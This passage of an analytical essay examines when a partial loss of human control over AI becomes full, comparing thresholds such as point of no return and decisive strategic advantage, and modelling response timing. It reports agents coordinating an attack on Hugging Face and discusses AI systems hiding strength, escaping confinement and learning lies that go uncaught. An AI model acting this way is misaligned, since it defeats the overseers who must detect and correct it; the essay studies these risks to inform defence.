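However, his historical examples also show the limits of resistance. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because the studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this leverage. A strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on their employer. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before people know how much they stand to lose.

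Some early choices are also hard to reverse. Jedlička's example is a British law of 1846 that settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. He thinks people who earn a living from AI might also have reason to oppose restrictions on it. He allows that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His argument makes a reversal more plausible, but it doesn't show that one would come in time.

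### Do recoveries show that society is coping?

A series of partial losses could be dangerous even if people recovered from every one. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids.

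Kasirzadeh is writing about catastrophe, and a society could collapse in this way without any AI system being out of control. But partial losses of control could be among the disruptions, and Barrett and colleagues apply the same distinction to how quickly people lose control. A partial loss would be brief or might not occur at all on the decisive path, while people might live with partial losses for decades on the accumulative path.

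Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag because she expects some local recoveries while society becomes more fragile overall. A region might retake its grid from AI systems, for example, but the effort may leave it with less money, exhausted staff and a public that no longer trusts the utility. Comparing how long successive recoveries take would help show whether the region is growing more fragile. If the first takes three weeks and the fifth takes three days, people are learning, but if recoveries are getting slower, each one may be bringing the region closer to failure.

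Gradual losses are also difficult to address at their source. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes them as unintentional and involving many agents, so there is no single system to switch off. Much of the response would have to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

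### Can people live with a loss that hasn't happened yet?

Stix and colleagues describe two ways society could reach a "state of vulnerability", where an AI needs only a trigger to cause a loss of control. People might create this state by giving an AI too many permissions, or the AI might create it by getting around its limits. Case B, where nobody can run the grid without the AI, is close to a local version of this state.

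Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "suspended" if it will happen at some point but hasn't yet. Safeguards may still be strong enough to hold the AI back, leaving people in control, or the AI may be quietly accumulating resources, and people may already be unable to stop it. Stix and colleagues warn that people may not know whether a loss is suspended, or why.

They also argue that every deployment in this state is "a roll of the dice", because each change to an AI system or its permissions alters the risk. If each change has a 1% chance of triggering a loss of control, the chance of at least one loss over 100 changes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the number of changes grows.

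That conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly the same. If the risk starts at 1% and people halve it with every change, the total chance of a loss never reaches 2%, however many changes they make. Stix and colleagues recommend trying to keep the loss suspended indefinitely through threat modelling, testing, monitoring and emergency plans, though they expect this to be difficult. Success depends on defenders learning faster than new AI systems create risks.

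They predict that society will eventually face either a Bounded or a Strict loss. They may be right, but this prediction is also compatible with partial losses staying partial, and it alone gives no reason to expect a Bounded loss to become a Strict one.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about defenders. They treat AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, that may transform society but will do so gradually. Narayanan separates inventing a new capability from the slower work of turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. If that work takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, institutions have time to adjust. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, with defences that don't all depend on controlling the AI.

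*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism, since AI, unlike electricity, could help design better versions of itself. But slow adoption would still give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, even if AI did turn out to be different.

### Where the two views part

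Much of the disagreement comes down to three premises.

| Premise | A partial loss tends to grow if… | A partial loss can stay limited if… |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of capability growth | AI systems improve faster than people can test, regulate and replace them | Adoption is slow enough for institutions and defences to keep up |
| Coordination among AI systems | Systems in different places help each other | Systems compete, and people can use some of them against others |
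| Human dependence | People lose the skills and leverage they need to recover control | People can manage without the AI, and the AI still needs people |

**Speed.** Recent evidence suggests that capabilities are growing rapidly. METR found that AI development at Anthropic had sped up sharply within a year, and Anthropic's own index shows Claude leading a fast-growing share of the work. These findings are much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals or utilities will adopt AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. Capabilities could grow quickly while adoption stays slow. But slow adoption offers little protection against an AI that escapes, since it could act without a utility first buying it.

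The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the strongest new evidence that a partial loss of control can grow. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI meant to work alone organised an attack together, though some refused to join. All of the agents were working for one company on the same test, so the incident doesn't show that AI systems from rival companies would cooperate. But rivalry may offer little protection if those systems share a flaw. Coordination matters less to gradual disempowerment, which could result from thousands of AI systems that each do what their owners want.

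The evidence on dependence is mixed and mostly small in scale. The trials with fraction problems suggest that skills can fade quickly, but Klarna rebuilt its customer-service staff. No study has tested whether a whole sector could recover after a generation without trained workers, and two years of evidence can't confirm or refute a prediction about decades.

The incidents of 2026 also provide some evidence on whether defenders adapt. OpenAI first responded by taking a compromised service offline, but its agents were back on the internet three days later. People eventually contained every incident, which somewhat supports the view that losses of control stay limited. But this was a fairly easy test, because the agents relied on their developers' computers and none is known to have resisted a shutdown.

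### A lasting category or only a stage?

If partial losses of control usually stay limited, they remain a separate category from full loss, and governments can treat them like industrial accidents. They can count them, set standards for how much risk to accept, and learn from each one. Some parts of society might stay out of human control for years while life went on elsewhere.

If partial losses usually grow, "partial" describes only the early stage of a full loss. The most important fact about a loss would then be how much time was left to reverse it. A government that tolerated losing control of its power grid because the electricity stayed on could be wasting the time in which it still had a chance to regain control.

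Some partial losses of control may be more likely to stay partial than others. A simple program that nobody can reach, and that cannot plan or earn money, could stay out of control for years without spreading. Case B spreads only if other regions make the same choices, although competition may push them to. A system that seeks resources and can support itself is much more likely to be at an early stage of a larger loss of control.

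Officials therefore have reason to ask how fast a loss is growing as well as how large it is. They could check whether the AI systems are gaining money, computers or influence over other institutions, and whether people are losing the staff and equipment they would need to recover. Suppose one group of AI systems holds a steady 5% of a country's computing power, and another holds 0.1% but doubles its share every four months. The second would overtake the first in less than two years, and it would be far easier to remove now.

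## Where does a partial loss of control become full?

A partial loss of control becomes full when no remaining group of people has a workable way to reverse it. Writers on AI risk use several other thresholds, including one that applies only after everyone is dead and one that can apply while every AI system is still under human control. A government that plans around the wrong threshold may act too late or treat a recoverable loss as hopeless.

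| Proposed threshold | The loss is full when… | What it measures | Could anyone observe it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is alive | Harm | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity has lost its long-term potential | Harm to the future, and reversibility | No, because it depends on futures that haven't happened |
| Permanent disempowerment | Nearly everyone has lost power for good | Extent, power and reversibility | The loss of power, perhaps, but not its permanence |
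| No clear path to regaining control | Nobody can see a way back | Reversibility | Yes, though people may have overlooked a way back |
| Decisive strategic advantage | AI systems could dominate the world if they tried | Power | Rarely, because AI systems could hide it |
| Majority of resources | AI systems hold more than half | Extent | Yes, if the records are reliable |
| Point of no return | People can no longer change the outcome | Reversibility | Usually only afterwards |

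### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction caused by AI systems would clearly be a full loss of control, because nobody would remain to regain it. But extinction is no use as a boundary for planning, because nobody would be there to observe it. Defining full loss as extinction would also leave out any world in which billions of people live under AI systems that they can never overrule.

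Existential catastrophe is a broader category. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines it similarly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the ways human civilisation could realistically develop.

To apply either definition, someone has to work out which futures are still possible and how good they would be, which Carlsmith shows is difficult. If humanity's potential means the best future still open to it, that potential would survive a takeover that nobody could undo, because the AI systems in control could still choose to build a wonderful civilisation, even if they were never going to.

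The other option is to look at the expected value of the future. Then bad news could count as an existential catastrophe. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might fall sharply, although nothing had happened to anybody. Neither Carlsmith nor Ord tries to resolve the problem.

Even if that problem were solved, this threshold would measure something other than control. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agent as part of "humanity", so if AI systems qualified and built a splendid civilisation, people could lose all control without an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks an outcome that good is unlikely. He gives a 95% probability that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he hasn't thought about this step very much. An existential catastrophe could also happen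 without any loss of control to AI, for example if an asteroid ended humanity's potential.

### Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone

Carlsmith's main argument has six steps, all concerning the years up to 2070, and a partial loss of control becomes full between the fourth and the fifth. In the fourth step, AI systems seek power in ways that nobody intended and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In the fifth, this power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.

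In 2021 Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability, assuming that the previous steps had happened. The first four were 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 13.5%. He gave the fifth step, from partial to full loss of control, 40%, which lowers the combined probability to about 5.4%. On these figures, a partial loss that did a trillion dollars of damage was somewhat more likely to stay partial than to become full. The individual figures deserve little weight, because Carlsmith called them unstable and by May 2022 had raised his overall estimate of an existential catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%.

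Carlsmith's threshold doesn't require one AI system to rule the world. Many systems could compete with each other and still leave people out of power. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have far less power than people even though no single person or institution rules the world.

Both his abstract and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates his argument, use the shorter phrase "full disempowerment of humanity", which omits the qualifications "permanently" and "nearly all". "Permanently" makes it impossible to confirm that the threshold has been crossed, because people might know they had lost power but could never finish checking that the loss was permanent. "Nearly all" doesn't specify how many people can escape. The phrase plainly fits if 1 million people out of 8 billion, about 0.01%, live in a free enclave, but it would be much harder to defend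 if 800 million did.

### Strategic advantage and share of resources

Another threshold is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". This threshold depends on what an AI system could do, so a system can cross it before doing any harm. It is therefore a better warning than extinction, if somebody can detect it.

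Detection would be difficult because an AI system planning to seize power would have good reason to hide its strength. Carlsmith argues that such a system might behave well long after its release, since acting openly wouldn't yet be worth the risk of people noticing and correcting it.

The threshold also depends on how strong the opposition is. According to a post on the EA Forum, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. People could therefore take away an AI system's advantage by improving their defences, without changing the system.

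Domination is a demanding standard because it may require being safe from every present and future attack, which is much harder than being able to threaten destruction. An AI system that could start a war but would not survive it has no decisive strategic advantage, yet it could still end civilisation. The standard is also hard to apply when many AI systems share power, since there might be no single system that could dominate the others. A government that watched only for a single dominant system could miss both cases.

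A majority share of resources is much easier to track. Statisticians could measure how much land, money or computing power AI systems hold, although the result would depend on which resource they chose. But a share of resources is weak evidence of who could overrule whom. For example, an army usually accounts for a small part of its country's economy, but whoever commands it may be able to seize the rest.

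### The point of no return

The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people who want to prevent a takeover should care less about the day it happens than about the last day on which they could have changed the outcome. He calls this the point of no return, and he defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It could come years before AI systems have any political power. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

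- A company has a superhuman AI system that is still confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems are embedded in the economy and improving faster than safety research. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.
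- AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

In the first example, people haven't lost any control of the system, but they can't prevent what comes next. The point of no return therefore comes before the start of a full loss, and people may still run almost everything in the time between them.

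Kokotajlo later added that forecasts about AI should concern *AI-induced* points of no return, not those caused by events such as nuclear war or a pandemic. A war could destroy the institutions that might have regulated AI, but that would be weak evidence of how fast AI was progressing.

A weakness of the idea is that a point of no return depends on who is trying to intervene and what they can do. A campaign group might lose its influence years before a government with an army and the power to close data centres does. A better way to contain AI systems, if someone invented one, would give the government more time. A claim that the point of no return has passed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose options have run out. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that influence might decline over several years, and that this may already have begun.

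People may also have the means to act but not the will. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could theoretically turn the AI systems off but no longer have enough geopolitical will to do so. A commenter objects that will fluctuates. Governments that refuse to act this year may act after the next election or disaster, so it is odd to call their refusal a point of no return. This objection seems right as long as people still have the means to act, but they can lose those means during a long period without will, for example when a utility lets its last trained operators retire.

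### Four hard cases

The thresholds give different answers in situations that fall between an ordinary failure and extinction.

- The revocable 90%: AI systems hold 90% of the world's resources, but people can take them back.
- The armed 5%: AI systems hold 5% of resources, including decisive military power.
- The enclave: AI systems run the world except for one free human community, which they leave alone but don't allow to expand.
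- The lost century: AI systems take control everywhere, and people get it back after a hundred years.

The last row of the table applies the definition from the start of this section.

| Threshold | Revocable 90% | Armed 5% | Enclave | Lost century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Existential catastrophe | No | Depends on what the AI systems do | Probably | Probably not |
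| Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | No | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, if the enclave is small | No |
| No clear path to regaining control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, until a path appears |
| Decisive strategic advantage | No | Yes, if they can dominate and not only destroy | Probably | Possibly, for a time |
| Majority of resources | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, for a time |
| Point of no return | Not yet | Passed | Passed | Depends on who could have acted |
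| No group has a workable way to reverse it | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on how people regain control |

The first two cases are enough to rule out a majority of resources as the boundary between partial and full loss of control. That boundary would count revocable AI control of 90% of resources as a full loss and an armed AI's control of 5% as something less, which is almost certainly backwards.

In the revocable case, people remain in control if they have kept the staff, equipment and records they need to take the resources back, even though they have delegated an enormous amount. If they have kept only the legal right to do so, the whole world is in the position of case B, where nobody can run the grid without the AI.

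Whether the armed 5% amounts to a full loss of control depends on what "decisive" means. If the AI systems can defeat every army and then hold what they have taken, no group of people can reverse the loss, even while 95% of the economy carries on as usual. If they can only threaten terrible destruction, the result might be a stand-off. Carlsmith considers the possibility of people sharing power with AI systems that they can't defeat without unacceptable harm, but he calls this "quite dire" and doubts it would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. Stand-offs between nuclear powers have lasted for decades partly because each side knows where to aim, whereas Carlsmith points out that AI systems may have no "return address" to retaliate against.

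People in the enclave control their own community, where they may vote, raise families and run their own hospitals. But they can't restore control to anyone else, so humanity as a whole has suffered a full loss. A full loss therefore doesn't require every person to be powerless. Bales gives a similar example, in which people keep the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. The loss would still be partial if the community had a real prospect of recovery, for example if it could secretly build the means to retake a neighbouring province.

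The lost century is the hardest of the four cases to classify because the answer depends on how it ends. If an underground movement spent three generations preparing and then won, some people always had a workable plan, however slow, so the loss was partial throughout. If the AI systems broke down or decided to hand power back, nobody had the means to regain control, so the loss was full, though temporary.

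Tests that require permanence would classify both versions as less than full. Over a million years that may be reasonable, since civilisation could still recover most of its potential. It is less reasonable for anyone born in the fifth year, who would probably live and die without ever having a say. People in the fifth year also could not know that the loss would end in the hundredth, so a definition that can be applied only after a century would be of no use to them. Declaring a loss permanent too early could also discourage the efforts that might have ended it.

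It is better to judge a loss of control by what people could do at the time, including what they could learn or build later. On this view, "full" means that no group has a workable way to regain control. Calling the loss "permanent" is a further claim about how long that will remain true.

### What could make a full loss permanent?

No human ruler has held power forever, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and their officials reinterpret the founding rules or change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make much more durable rule technologically feasible. AGI could perfectly preserve detailed statements of many different sets of values far into the future. It could also support institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and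 plausibly trillions.

For a loss of control to last, AI systems must be able to both repair their computers and keep their goals. Without repairs, they would eventually stop working, and if their goals drifted, they might one day stop trying to keep people from regaining control. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, neither kind of decay is inevitable, and people who had lost control couldn't count on outlasting the AI systems as earlier generations outlasted dictators.

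Their claim is about what would be possible. It doesn't establish that AI systems that escaped human control would want to preserve their values so carefully, or would be good enough at it. The same technology could also help a human government make its rule permanent, so lock-in could happen whether humans or AI systems are in charge.

*What is lock-in* collects several definitions of lock-in. In one, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably stay true for a very long time. Riedel, the physicist who co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, has a narrower definition based on Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Under Riedel's definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life that originates on Earth.

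The broader definition suits loss of control better. Suppose ten rival AI systems fought over territory, and their values shifted from decade to decade. Under Riedel's definition, this would not be lock-in, because there would be no singleton and no stable set of values. But if none of the ten ever let people back into power, people could be excluded for as long as they would be under a single ruler.

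### How late is too late?

A simple model shows why people may have to act long before a loss becomes full. Suppose people can recover control only while AI systems hold less than 10% of some important resource, such as computing power. The 10% figure is invented and stands for whatever share would let the systems block a recovery. Also suppose that the systems' share doubles every 4 months, and that a response takes 12 months to work once people decide to act.

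During those 12 months the share will double three times. To finish before it reaches 10%, people have to start before it passes 10% / 2³, or 1.25%. In general:

latest safe share = critical share / 2^(response time / doubling time)

If the AI systems already hold 2%, they will pass 10% in a little over nine months, so a response that starts today will arrive almost three months late. People still hold 98% at this point, so someone who looked only at the size of the share might think there was plenty of time. In this model, the point of no return is at 1.25%, and full loss begins a year later, at 10%.

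The latest safe share changes a great deal with the speed of each side:

| Doubling time | 3-month response | 6-month response | 12-month response | 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.5% | 1.25% | 0.16% | 0.002% |
| 4 months | 5.9% | 3.5% | 1.25% | 0.16% |
| 8 months | 7.7% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 1.25% |
| 12 months | 8.4% | 7.1% | 5% | 2.5% |

Halving the response time helps exactly as much as doubling the time the AI systems take to double their share, because only the ratio of the two times matters. A country that had rehearsed and could respond in three months could wait until the systems held almost 6%, whereas one that needed two years would have to start responding at 0.16%, when hardly anyone would have heard of the problem.

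Twelve months may be optimistic for a worldwide response. Carlsmith compares the problem with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, partly because harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to attribute. But if a response took 30 years and the share doubled every four months, no starting share would be small enough to be safe.

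Real growth wouldn't follow the model's smooth curve. It might slow as the AI systems ran out of easy gains, or jump if they captured a large data centre overnight. Systems that behaved well until they were ready to act might show no growth in their share beforehand. The model also measures power by a single share, which can be badly wrong, as the armed 5% shows. And it doesn't cover a region that becomes dependent on AI without the AI gaining anything.

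Perhaps the most important omission is that a response can come in stages. Suppose that the share is 2% and that, two months after the decision to act, cloud companies stop renting computers to the AI systems. By then the share has grown to about 2.8%. If the restriction lengthens the doubling time from four months to eight, the share will be about 6.7% when the full response is ready ten months later. A loss that looked irreversible would then be recoverable. A warning that it is already "too late" can therefore be wrong if it leaves out an available measure. Conversely, a loss that looked recoverable could become irreversible if the AI systems detected the preparations and sped up their growth.

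### Acting before anyone agrees on the boundary

No experiment could safely establish the critical share, and experts might disagree about it indefinitely. They can still choose a level at which to act without agreeing on it. Similarly, officials who close a riverside road during a flood rarely know the exact depth at which a car would float, but they know that the water is below that depth and rising.

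In this model, experts can disagree widely about when people would lose the ability to recover and still agree on a trigger for responding. Suppose one expert thinks it would happen once AI systems held a 5% share, and another thinks it would take 40%. If the share doubles every 4 months and a response takes 12 months, the response must start by a share of about 0.6% on the first estimate and 5% on the second. A trigger at 0.5% would be early enough for both. The estimates differ by a factor of eight, which is three doublings, so the deadlines are only a year apart.

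Mistakes about the speed of growth or response are more dangerous than mistakes about the critical share. If the share actually doubled every three months and the response took 18 months, a critical share of 10% would put the latest safe share at 0.16%, so a trigger at 0.5% would come too late. It therefore makes sense to spend more effort on measuring growth and practising the response than on settling exactly where a full loss begins.

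Officials also have to be able to tell when the trigger has been reached. *Signals in the Noise* found that they are much more likely to do so with access to private records. Even good records may be out of date. If the reported share is four months old and the doubling time is four months, the true share is twice the reported one, so officials would have to set the trigger at half the intended level.

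Waiting for obvious misbehaviour would be a poor way to tell when a partial loss of control is becoming full. Carlsmith hopes that early, weak systems will give people "warning shots", such as lying or breaking out of confinement. But he expects these to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will catch. If developers train a system by penalising the lies they catch, it may also learn to tell only lies they won't catch. A year without warning shots could therefore mean that the problem had gone away or that the systems had become better at hiding it.

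An early trigger will produce false alarms, and whether they are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. Suppose a full loss would do 1,000 times as much harm as responding, and a response works half the time. Responding is then worthwhile if the chance that the partial loss would otherwise become full is more than 1 in 500. This kind of argument needs restraint, because anyone can justify almost any measure by claiming that the possible loss is large enough. The calculation also leaves out the effect of false alarms on later responses. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", and a government that shut down its power grid for two false alarms might not get permission to do it again.

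Starting with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo would solve both problems. At 0.5%, officials could demand access to the private records, stop the AI systems from acquiring more computers and move the response team into position. They could wait for stronger evidence before shutting the systems down, as long as they would still have time to finish the remaining steps.
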